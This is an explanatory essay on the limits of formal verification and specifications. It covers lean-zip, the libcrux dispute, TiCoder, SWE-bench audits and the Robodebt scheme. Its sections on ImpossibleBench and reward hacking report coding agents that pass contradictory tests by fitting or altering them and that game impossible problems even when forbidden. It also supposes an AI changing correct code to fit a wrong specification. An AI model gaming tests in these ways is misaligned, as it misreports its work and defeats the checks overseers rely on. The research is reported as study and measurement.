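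Proofs of this kind predate AI provers. In a doctoral thesis, Senjak (2018) programmed a compressor for Deflate, the format zlib uses, in another proof language, Coq, and proved that decompression reverses it. The project ran into problems with memory and running time. The 2026 work was new because a general-purpose AI did it in about a week.

A useless program would satisfy the theorem. If *C* and *D* both return their input unchanged, then *D*(*C*(*x*, *ℓ*)) = *x* for all data, but nothing gets smaller. The specification is therefore too loose, in the sense used for the invoice rules. It doesn't limit the size of the compressed file or require a higher level to compress more. It also doesn't cover speed, which matters a great deal in a compression library. The decompressor in ImperialViolet's trial ran ten times slower than the standard tool despite its proofs.

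The theorem also covers only files made by lean-zip's own compressor. Real decompressors receive files from other programs, including damaged files and malicious ones. Lean-zip's other theorems, which deal with parts of the format, and the tests from zlib partly address these cases. A tiny file can still expand until it exhausts a computer's memory, which the project's description page, kim-em's *lean-zip*, lists as a known limitation. Users can cap the output when decompressing a file in one go, but must track its total size themselves when decompressing piece by piece.

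### 105 million test runs

In April 2026 a blogger gave a Claude agent a weekend to break lean-zip, and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might give up if it knew the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed software many random or altered inputs and record which ones make it crash. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib. After about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, four inputs had caused crashes, and the agent had traced two faults.

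Neither was a memory error in the Lean code. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, and attackers often exploit such errors to take over a computer. Compression libraries written in C have had many of them, so this result is impressive, but it is less clear how much the theorems contributed to it. The part of lean-zip that opens archives had no theorems, and it had no memory errors of its own either. Lean's built-in checks on how code uses memory probably explain much of the result, and running the same test on an unverified Lean program would help to show how much.

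One of the two faults was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that handles memory and files for every compiled Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime set aside 24 + *n* bytes, the extra 24 for its own records. Computers usually store such sizes as 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If a file gave the size of its contents as *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum came to 23, so the runtime set aside 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read far more than that into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. According to Lean's release notes, the developers fixed the fault on April 14, and the program now stops with an out-of-memory error.

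The other fault was in lean-zip's archive reader. Each entry in a ZIP archive has a header that gives the entry's size. When a header in a 156-byte file gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the reader requested that much memory and crashed. The ordinary unzip program first checks the stated size against the real size of the file.

The runtime fault violated an unproved assumption behind every theorem about lean-zip, that the runtime behaves according to Lean's logic. The crash came from a missing specification, since nobody had stated what the archive reader should do with a header that contained false information. The distinction isn't always sharp. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) illustrates this with a famous error in binary search. Programmers had proved the method correct for whole numbers of any size, but numbers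 on real computers can overflow. One can say that they proved the wrong property or that they made a false assumption. The remedies differ, though. Engineers can test the runtime harder or verify it, but more proofs about the compressor would never have revealed the crash in the archive reader.

### The trusted base

A proof's trusted base is everything that must work correctly for its conclusion to hold. For a theorem in pure mathematics, this is mostly the proof checker's kernel. For a proof about a running program, it also includes the hardware, the operating system, the runtime and the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions.

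The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits built is harmless to mathematicians who check the list of axioms, but the underlying fault was more serious for software. Proofs about a program use the logical definition of each function, while the computer runs the compiled version. These disagreed for a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When asked for one byte at an impossibly distant position, the logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A program that relied on this function could have printed an entire password despite a valid proof that it never revealed more than one byte.

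Timing causes a similar problem. De Moura imagines an AI rewriting an encryption library so that its running time depends slightly on the secret key, which would let an eavesdropper work out the key. He says a proof of constant running time would catch this at once. That is true if the proof covers the machine instructions. A proof about the source code isn't enough, because compilers sometimes turn constant-time code into instructions whose running time varies with the key. De Moura acknowledges that such proofs have to be at the right level.

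The kernel is also part of the trusted base. De Moura relies on independent kernels to expose its errors, but kernels that share a design can share errors. According to the account quoted by skybrian, the error behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was also in Lean4Lean, which had copied the relevant part of the official kernel. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that anyone who reviewed the proof could see the cheat. It also predicts that a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year, though not everyone in the discussion agreed.

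### The dispute over libcrux

A specification can also contain errors, and in 2026 two companies argued publicly about several. Cryspen maintains libcrux, a cryptographic library, which it has partly verified using the proof system F\*. The library includes ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper has a quantum computer. People wrote most of this code before AI could do such work, but verified code written by AI could have the same errors.

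In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux produced different keys from the same starting value on different machines. The cause was an unverified routine for processors that lack a certain instruction. In February 2026, *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography*, a paper from the rival cryptography firm Symbolic Software, reported more faults. In one of them, a verified decryption function correctly reported an error when it received a forged message, but the unverified code around it crashed. A programmer had disabled the correct error handling, which was on the next line. Symbolic Software objected most to the marketing, which promised "the highest level of assurance".

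In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026) replied that proofs had never covered the whole library. He admitted writing the faulty routine himself and said his test machines never ran it. He also described HACL\*, an older verified library used in Firefox and Linux. In nine years, its developers had twice found errors in the specifications, and most of the other faults were in small unverified pieces of C. He argued that verification lets reviewers concentrate on those pieces, and said Cryspen was rewriting its documentation to be more precise. He added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux so far.

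Symbolic Software took this as an invitation, and in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* it listed three errors in the ML-KEM specification and proofs. The simplest concerns rounding. ML-KEM shrinks numbers between 0 and 3,328 to *d* bits and later expands them again. To expand *y*, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2*ᵈ* and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before it divides, and then rounding down:

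(3,329 · *y* + 2*ᵈ*⁻¹) / 2*ᵈ*.

In the expanding step, Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of 2*ᵈ*⁻¹. Somebody had apparently copied the 1,664 from the shrinking step, where it is correct because that step divides by 3,329. With *d* = 1, the specification expanded 0 to 832 instead of 0. Another formula in the specification left out a required transformation. The third error was in a proof, which included the false statement that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit into a single bit.

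The code that Cryspen shipped did all of these calculations correctly. Checking the proof would have exposed the rounding error, because the correct code did not match the wrong definition and the proof would have failed. Symbolic Software argues that even a complete proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition, which can't be right for this error. The error went unnoticed for about 18 months because the build settings made F\* accept the relevant proof without checking it. The false statement about 12-bit numbers survived for the same reason, although Cryspen's documentation listed that module as fully verified.

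Bhargavan wrote that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, but Symbolic Software searched the project and found no automatic process that ever turned on the checks for the slow modules, which the default settings skip. His statement about verified code was published before these findings and doesn't address them. Part of what Cryspen called verified was not, though his statement may still hold for the shipped code in a narrow sense, since none of the three errors made a program misbehave.

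Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software has since counted 13 faults in libcrux and a related library (*Verification Theatre*, 2026). Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications or proofs. Cryspen fixed two of the nine in March and credited the finder, according to Symbolic Software (2026). Bhargavan later conceded to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories" (quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*).

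### What people still have to decide

De Moura's argument holds up well for the properties that people proved. In lean-zip and libcrux, every fault that made a program misbehave was in code without a proof. He also says that proving exposes wrong assumptions, because the proof gets stuck on them. The rounding error would have been a good example if anyone had run the check. The argument is weaker as a reason to trust a whole program, because the part an attacker reaches first can lack proofs even when another part has excellent ones.

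Somebody therefore has to decide what to prove. A useful theorem about the archive reader would be that it either extracts any file it receives or reports an error, and never uses more memory than the user allows. For complicated calculations, De Moura suggests an easier way to write the specification, in which a person writes a slow program that is obviously correct and the AI proves that a fast one always gives the same answer. Other aims are harder to specify formally. Computer Things describes programs that pad text to a given width, with proofs that the result has the right number of characters. But people wanted the text to line up on the screen, which also depends on the font and the alphabet. De Moura notes that a specification for a medical device or a voting system involves values, and that making it formal doesn't settle who should choose them.

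An AI can draft the specification, as Claude did for lean-zip, but a person should read it especially carefully. If an AI's only goal is to complete a proof, it might respond to an error like Cryspen's by changing the correct code to match the wrong formula. The proof would then succeed, but the program would no longer follow the standard.

People also have to decide what to assume. Verifying every processor and operating system would be impractical, so a firm might accept a widely used compiler but insist on extra tests of a runtime that handles files from strangers. These decisions need revisiting because an update to any of those layers can make an old assumption false.

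Finally, users need to know where the proved part ends. The main theorem of lean-zip takes a minute to read, but a user cannot learn from it that the library also contains an unproved archive reader. A list of verified modules helps only if it is accurate, so generating it from the proofs the checker ran is safer than maintaining it by hand. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library as in libcrux, but found that the two projects differed greatly in how they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

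## Everyday programming: turning a request into something checkable

Most programs are never formally proved correct. Someone describes what they want in a sentence or two, an AI system writes the code, and the person tries it to see whether it seems to work. In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for the extreme version, in which people accept the code with little or no review. The request is then the only statement of what the program should do, and ordinary requests can often be read in more than one way.

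In *Intent Formalization*, Shuvendu Lahiri (2026) of Microsoft Research gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or it could drop every number that appears more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. Models typically write the first program. That suits someone cleaning up a mailing list, but someone looking for customers who ordered exactly once needs the second. For that user, the first program would run without errors and produce tidy output, but the result would be wrong. A human programmer might know from the context which one the user meant, or might ask.

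Lahiri's remedy is intent formalization, which automatically translates what a person informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. The translation can be partial. Mathematicians who put an Erdős problem into Lean need the whole statement to be right, but here one example, that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should give [1, 3, 4], is enough to rule out the wrong reading.

### From single tests to generated programs

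Lahiri describes a range of specifications, which differ in how much of a program's behaviour they fix.

| Specification | What it could state for the second reading | How a machine uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] must give [1, 3, 4] | Runs the program on that one list |
| Code contract | Every number in the result appears exactly once in the input | Checks each result while the program is running |
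| Logical contract | The same condition, for every possible list | Proves it before the program runs |
| Special-purpose language | The complete behaviour | Generates the program from it |

Tests take little effort and work in any programming language. A code contract covers more because it checks every input the program actually receives, but it catches an error only when the error occurs. Logical contracts cover all possible inputs before the program runs, as the theorem about lean-zip does, but they take more effort and need a suitable language, such as Dafny or F\*, which Cryspen used.

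Lahiri writes the code contract for the second reading as two lines of Python:

`all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)`

`all(x in result for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)`

The first line requires every number in the result to appear exactly once in the input, and the second requires every such number to be in the result. Together they reject [1, 2, 3, 4], because 2 appears twice in the input. But they accept [1, 1, 3, 4], because neither line forbids repeats in the result, and [4, 3, 1], because neither specifies an order. The contract settles the ambiguity Lahiri wrote it for but leaves two smaller gaps, one of which almost any user would mind.

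Language models can draft such contracts. Lahiri reports that model-drafted contracts caught one in eight of the faults in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real faults from large Java projects. The research used GPT-4 and other models of its time, so current models would probably do better. People still have to read the drafts, and some contracts are more worth reading than others. A single rule that must always hold for a whole module, such as that a sorted list stays sorted, can replace hundreds of contracts about individual functions.

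At the far end of the range, a compiler generates the whole program from a formal description. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, a system for network message formats, which are defined in long prose documents. AI agents translate these documents into a special-purpose language called 3D and use generated test messages to refine the translation. A compiler then produces a parser, the program that reads the messages, and guarantees that it matches the 3D description. The system has done this for 20 standard formats. The AI can still mistranslate the documents, so a reviewer should concentrate on that step.

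### Soundness and completeness

A specification is sound if it never rejects a correct result, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. In the notation for invoices, a sound specification has an *S* that contains all of *I*, and a complete one has an *S* that contains nothing outside *I*. ("Soundness" has a different meaning for a proof checker such as Lean's kernel.)

Nobody can compute these properties directly, because the intent is in somebody's head. Lahiri estimates them from a set of tests, each with an input *i* and a correct output *o*. The specification is sound on these tests if it accepts every pair (*i*, *o*). To estimate completeness, software changes each correct output to make wrong ones and calculates the share of these that the specification rejects. Neither estimate requires a finished program, so people can find a bad specification before anyone writes code to fit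 it.

Lahiri applies this to a request for the elements that two lists *a* and *b* have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification in Dafny with two conditions:

*x* is in the result ⇒ *x* is in *a* and *x* is in *b*

no element appears twice in the result.

Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong". For *a* = [1, 2, 3] and *b* = [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3]. The specification accepts it, so it is sound on this test. Of four wrong results, the specification rejects [2, 3, 4] because 4 is not in *a*, and [2, 2, 3] because 2 appears twice. It accepts the other two, [2] and the empty list, so its completeness score is 2/4. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification for any two lists, much as a compressor that changes nothing satisfies the main theorem of lean-zip.

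Replacing the one-way arrow with "if and only if" fixes this, because an element must then be in the result exactly when it is in both lists. The specification then rejects all four wrong results. Across the whole collection, the automatic method found five problems that the human reviewers had missed. Three specifications had the wrong label, and copying errors had made two others inconsistent.

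The scores depend on how good the tests are. If every test for "remove duplicates" expects one copy of each number, a specification that matches them will score perfectly even if the user wanted the other reading. It is also hard to invent wrong results that resemble the mistakes people and AI systems really make. Lahiri concludes that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right, so the problem becomes how to ask them without wasting their time.

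### Asking the user

People who could not write a contract can often tell whether an example is right. TiCoder, a system from Lahiri's group, relies on this. The user describes a function, and a language model writes many candidate programs and many candidate tests. TiCoder then runs every test on every program and looks for the test that divides the programs most evenly. If *p* programs pass a test and *f* fail it, the test's score is

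min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*).

Suppose that 60 of 100 candidate programs for "remove duplicates" keep one copy of each number and 40 drop the repeated numbers entirely. They all return the same output for [1, 2, 3], so a test with that list scores 0 because it can't eliminate any of them. A test with [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] scores 40/60, or about 0.67. TiCoder asks the user whether the output for this list should be [1, 3, 4], and either answer eliminates at least 40 programs. TiCoder repeats this with the remaining programs, up to a set number of questions. It then gives the user a ranked list of the programs that are left and the approved tests, which can be used to check later changes to the code.

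The user can also answer that the test makes no sense, in which case TiCoder discards nothing. This happened in a task whose reference solution fails on an empty list. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 passed a test on the empty list, 11 gave a different answer and 61 crashed. TiCoder ignores crashes when it scores tests, so this test scored 8/11, the highest of all, and TiCoder used up a question on it without ruling out any candidates.

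Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested the method with 15 people, six from industry and nine from universities. Each participant did three short tasks, each with a different version of the assistant. Every task had five programs, one correct and four with errors that GPT-3.5 had made. The participant had to identify the correct program or say that there was none.

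| Version of the assistant | Correct judgments | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs, asks nothing | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| First asks whether two tests are right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| First asks for the correct output on two inputs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was the only statistically significant difference in accuracy. The differences in time were not significant, so the questions did not noticeably slow people down. Both versions with questions significantly reduced mental load.

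People made errors when supplying an answer that they did not make when judging a proposed one. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When the assistant proposed that [1, 2, 4, 6] should give 0, everyone agreed. When it asked people to supply the answer, half typed 3, apparently forgetting that the count starts at 0. A single wrong answer from the user eliminates every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might also have approved a 3 if the assistant had proposed it. Users could face wrong proposals fairly often. In a simulation of an earlier version, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) reports that the first proposed test was right for only 61% of problems in one benchmark and 73% in another.

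The study was small, and its set-up somewhat favoured TiCoder. The researchers chose tests they knew would eliminate one or two of the five programs, so participants who answered correctly had only three or four left to compare. This also made a blind guess more likely to succeed, which explains a small part of the rise. Participants could not edit the request or the code, and each function was only a few lines long. Checking a proposed test by hand is much harder when the program updates a database or when the answer is something like the hundredth prime number.

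Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated an ideal user on 427 short Python exercises. GPT-4-32k's first program was right 67% of the time. After the simulated user answered one yes-or-no question, the top program was right 82% of the time, compared with 81% when the researchers put all the benchmark's tests into the request. At least one of the model's 100 attempts was correct in 87% of the exercises, so the model could usually write the right program, and the question helped pick it out. Current models are much better at exercises this short, so the size of the gain is out of date.

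Better models may even make ambiguities harder to find, because TiCoder can detect one only when the candidate programs disagree. If all 100 programs keep one copy of each number, no test distinguishes them, and a user who wanted the repeated numbers removed entirely will not get a useful question.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

Programmers usually have tests long before they have any other formal specification, and AI companies use tests to train and compare coding models. The best-known comparison has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the AI receives the project's code and a report of a fault or missing feature, then writes a change. Software then runs tests that the AI has not seen, which accompanied the original human solution.

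In the projects themselves, somebody proposes a change as a "pull request", and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared such decisions with test results. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average, and the agent passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

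All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not do the main job properly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, so the agent had saved work without finishing the task. These were demanding projects with hundreds of contributors, and a small internal tool might not need the same standard.

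The second comparison was larger and used real maintainers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 original human solutions that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

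Maintainers rejected some of these changes because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others fixed the reported problem but broke something else, or did not fix it at all, and the tests should have caught those failures. Whether verbose or unconventional code also counts as a failure depends on whose intent matters. The user who reported the fault may be happy with any program that works, but the maintainer has to read and modify the code for years.

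METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, while human contributors normally revise their work after comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. Newer models have probably closed part of the gap. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% in June 2026 on the hardest level of FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades code quality as well as running hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 13.4%. The tasks at that level are also hard to solve, so poor code quality explains only part of the low score.

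A person's approval is also a noisy measure of intent. The 68% means that maintainers turned down nearly a third of the solutions that their own projects had already accepted. The reviewers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and some of the old solutions may no longer have met current standards, which may explain some of the rejections.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can reject correct code as well as miss errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which experienced engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, those that an older OpenAI model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the request left open. For example, one report asked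 for a diagram tool to show the types of variables. The tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the report, so a correct solution that used another name failed.

In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for. One human solution fixed three faults in a modular arithmetic function, and its tests covered all three, but the AI received a description of only one. Models often fixed that fault but failed the tests for the other two.

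A model could still pass some of these tests if the human solution had been in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an option called `edit_only`, which the request did not mention. The model's written reasoning included the fact that this option had appeared in a later release. Its success showed memorization of the project's history, which would not help with a new request.

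METR assumed that a maintainer would reject any change that failed the tests, and checked this on a few failed changes. The tests had rejected a valid solution in only one of 27 problems. OpenAI found a much higher rate because it had selected problems that a strong model kept failing, where overly strict tests would be more common.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Some of the tests were too strict and others too lax. Even by the lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks are intact, so a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some of the broken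 ones. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice as often as the agents did.

Skilled programmers wrote these tests, which had served their original purpose well. A programmer writes tests to check one particular solution, after discussing the problem with colleagues. Without that discussion and solution, the same tests can describe poorly what the users wanted.

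### Tests that contradict the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied what coding agents do when a test is wrong. The researchers altered the tests of existing benchmarks so that no program could satisfy both the tests and the written request. If a function should return 4 for the input 2, one version of the altered tests required 5, and another required both 4 and 5. For the tasks from SWE-bench, the researchers discarded an altered version if either the original human solution or the unchanged code could pass it.

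The agent had instructions to follow the written request, and to stop and explain if the tests contradicted it. The right score is therefore zero, and any pass means the agent satisfied the tests instead of the request or changed the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the tasks with contradictory tests. On short, self-contained problems with one altered value, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

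Clearer instructions helped a great deal on the short problems. GPT-5 passed 92% of them when the tests were contradictory and the instructions were loose. The strictest wording, which told it to stop if it found a faulty test and not to shape the code to fit, reduced this to 1%, although another OpenAI model, o3, still passed 33%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, strict wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

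Giving the agent a way to call a person worked better there. In the main experiment, an agent that submitted a failing solution received an error report and had to continue for a fixed number of turns, despite the instruction to stop. In another version, it could flag the task for a human, which ended the run at once. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This keeps a human in the loop without taking much of their time, because they hear only about requests that seem faulty. But it relies on the agent to recognise and report the fault, so it can't replace an independent check.

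Two other precautions had drawbacks. Hiding the tests from the agent brought the rate close to zero, but the agent then did worse on ordinary tasks, where tests give useful feedback. Zhong and colleagues also had AI models review the agents' work. The reviewers' catch rate was 86–89% on the short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

OpenAI's audits found many real tasks in which the tests and the request disagreed, so agents will meet such conflicts in ordinary work, even though no sensible team would create them on purpose. Newer models also still game tests. According to *Reward Hacking*, which summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model gamed 37.5% of Anthropic's set of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the instructions forbade it. The older Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45.0%, and 37.5% when the instructions forbade it.

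Zhong and colleagues observed that more capable models generally had higher cheating rates. The British government's AI Security Institute found no clear relation between the two, and thinks the way developers train a model matters as much as its ability. The two evaluations used different tasks and sets of models, and the lower rates of later Claude models fit the institute's finding better. But newer models do not always cheat less. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR found GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of cheating on software tasks of any public model it had tested.

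That rate made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, treats a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the instructions ruled it out. That definition suits measurement, since the score is misleading either way. It is less suitable for deciding what a particular agent did wrong, because an agent told to "pass all tests" has been given a different task from one told to follow the request.

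### Writing specifications and leaving the code to AI

Lahiri expects people to read less and less of the code that runs for them, and wants specifications to become the main way they tell AI what to do. De Moura's case for verified software leads to the same division of labour. Many programmers already practise a lighter form called specification-driven development. With tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit, they write the requirements in ordinary language, and the AI works from that document instead of a one-line request. This makes it easier to trace code back to the reason for it. But a machine can't check such a document, as Lahiri points out, and its sentences can be as ambiguous as the original request. For example, the requirement "the result must not contain duplicates" allows both [1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, 3, 4].

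People objected to programming in ordinary language long before AI coding tools existed. In his 1970s essay *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that formal notation makes hard problems easier because it rules out a lot of nonsense that is difficult to avoid in ordinary prose. Critics of specification-driven development add that a description exact enough to determine everything a program does is itself a program, so the person who writes it is still programming, perhaps in a worse language.

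Some of the evidence supports the view that a detailed enough specification is itself code. Lahiri says of 3DGen that "the specification *is* the program". OpenAI's audits also support this view. For the request about the diagram tool to match its tests, somebody would have had to name the function `get_annotation` in advance, and a request that lists every function and option is close to being code.

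However, an exact specification can leave out much of what a program must contain. The corrected specification for common elements is two lines long and doesn't include a method for finding them. One program might compare every element of one list with every element of the other, which takes a trillion comparisons for two lists of a million. Another might build an index first and need only a few million steps. Both satisfy the specification, and the user can leave the choice to the AI, perhaps with a limit on running time. Even a specification that is itself a program, such as the slow but obviously correct version de Moura suggests, can be much easier to get right than the fast program.

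The objection is therefore strongest where people care about nearly every detail. A payroll system has rules for overtime, sick pay and dozens of exceptions, and the specification has to include each one or the AI will have to guess. That specification would be about as long as the code and need as much checking. Writing a specification saves a lot of work for sorting, compression or searching, because the result people want is short to state and the hard part is computing it efficiently.

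Some of what the maintainers in METR's study wanted falls outside this dispute. Software can enforce a project's formatting rules, but nobody has an exact definition of code that colleagues will find easy to follow. A person has to read the code to judge that, or the team has to decide that readability no longer matters because only AI will maintain the code.

TiCoder suggests an easier division of work, in which the AI proposes examples and people only have to be exact where plausible programs differ. Extending this beyond short functions is an open problem, because generating enough versions of a large program to find where they differ takes a lot of computation. Most programming also means changing existing software. Someone who asks for a faster search page assumes that the search results, prices and login will stay the same, but the existing tests check only the behavior that somebody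 thought to test.

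## Robodebt: a fixed rule that calculated the wrong thing

The Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to try to recover welfare payments from people it believed had under-reported their earnings. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and became one of the best-known failures of automation in government. It used a deterministic program, not AI, to apply a fixed rule that calculated the wrong thing.

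Much of what the public knows about the scheme comes from a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence. It reported in July 2023, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces its overview. Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, responded in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023) that the scheme was "just ordinary human decision-making applied at scale". He is right about the calculation, because people chose the rule and the software applied it.

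### Income averaging

Many Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported these earnings to the Department of Human Services, which used them to set payments. Employers reported earnings to the tax office, but often only as a total for the year. Robodebt compared the two sets of records. It divided an employer's total evenly among the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's income in each one. If this average was high enough to reduce the benefit, and the person did not explain the difference, the department demanded the money back.

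For example, a student might receive benefits from July to December and earn nothing in those 13 fortnights. In January the student stops claiming and starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight for the next 13 fortnights. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so the employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The program divides this by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which the student earned nothing.

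Suppose that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, which is simpler than the real scale. On an income of $1,000, the student should have received only

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $75.

The program therefore calculates an overpayment of $425 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,525 in total, even though the student reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The department also added a 10% penalty to such debts, which would bring the bill to $6,077.50.

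More generally, let *P*ₜ be the payment a person received in fortnight *t*, *y*ₜ the person's actual income in that fortnight, and *B*(*y*) the benefit due on an income of *y*. If *Y* is the total that the employer reported for *n* fortnights, then, adding up over the fortnights on benefits,

debt under the law = Σ (*P*ₜ − *B*(*y*ₜ))

debt under Robodebt = Σ (*P*ₜ − *B*(*Y*/*n*)).

Averaged income matches actual income when somebody earns the same amount every fortnight, but many welfare recipients have casual or seasonal work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, notes in Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

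The same substitution can hide real overpayments. Someone who receives the example benefit all year, earns $2,000 in one fortnight and reports none of it is overpaid by $500. Averaged over the year, that income is only $77 a fortnight, which is below the $150 threshold, so the program finds no debt. Averaging could therefore err in both directions, like the invoice rule that compared totals to the cent but ignored the goods receipt.

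The result also depended on the dates in the employer's report. If the student's employer had stated that the job ran from January to June, the program would have divided $26,000 by 13 and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

Parliament had written its intent into the Social Security Act 1991, which based entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that someone who earned little in one fortnight would get help in that fortnight. When the Federal Court approved a settlement with the scheme's victims, Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, explained that a debt was invalid if the payment depended on fortnightly income, the government had assumed by averaging that the person earned more than they had reported, and it had relied only on tax data, with no evidence that the person was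 likely to have earned a constant amount. Averaging was therefore acceptable when there was evidence that the person had a steady wage.

The software also had ordinary faults. For example, it sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Fixing every such fault, and even proving that the program averaged correctly, would not have made the debts lawful. Cryspen's specification for ML-KEM had a similar problem, but that was a copying error no one had noticed, whereas officials knew about the problem with averaging. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging might not be consistent with it. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income.

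The government wanted savings, and averaging income for every discrepancy looked likely to produce a lot of them. The law had a different aim, and the people who wrote the specification had strong reasons not to compare the two aims. So it is a little misleading to call Robodebt a failure to translate an intent into a rule.

### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. It treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate, and its staff examined about 20,000 files a year, selecting those that had the largest discrepancies and were most likely to involve overpayments. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Officers occasionally used averaging, often after the recipient agreed that it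 reflected their real income.

Robodebt treated the discrepancy itself as grounds for a debt. The original plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and the department wanted to handle most of them online with as little staff involvement as possible. After the full launch in September 2016, it sent 20,000 letters a week. The cost of human investigation had limited how many people a mistake could affect, and automation removed both the investigation and that limit.

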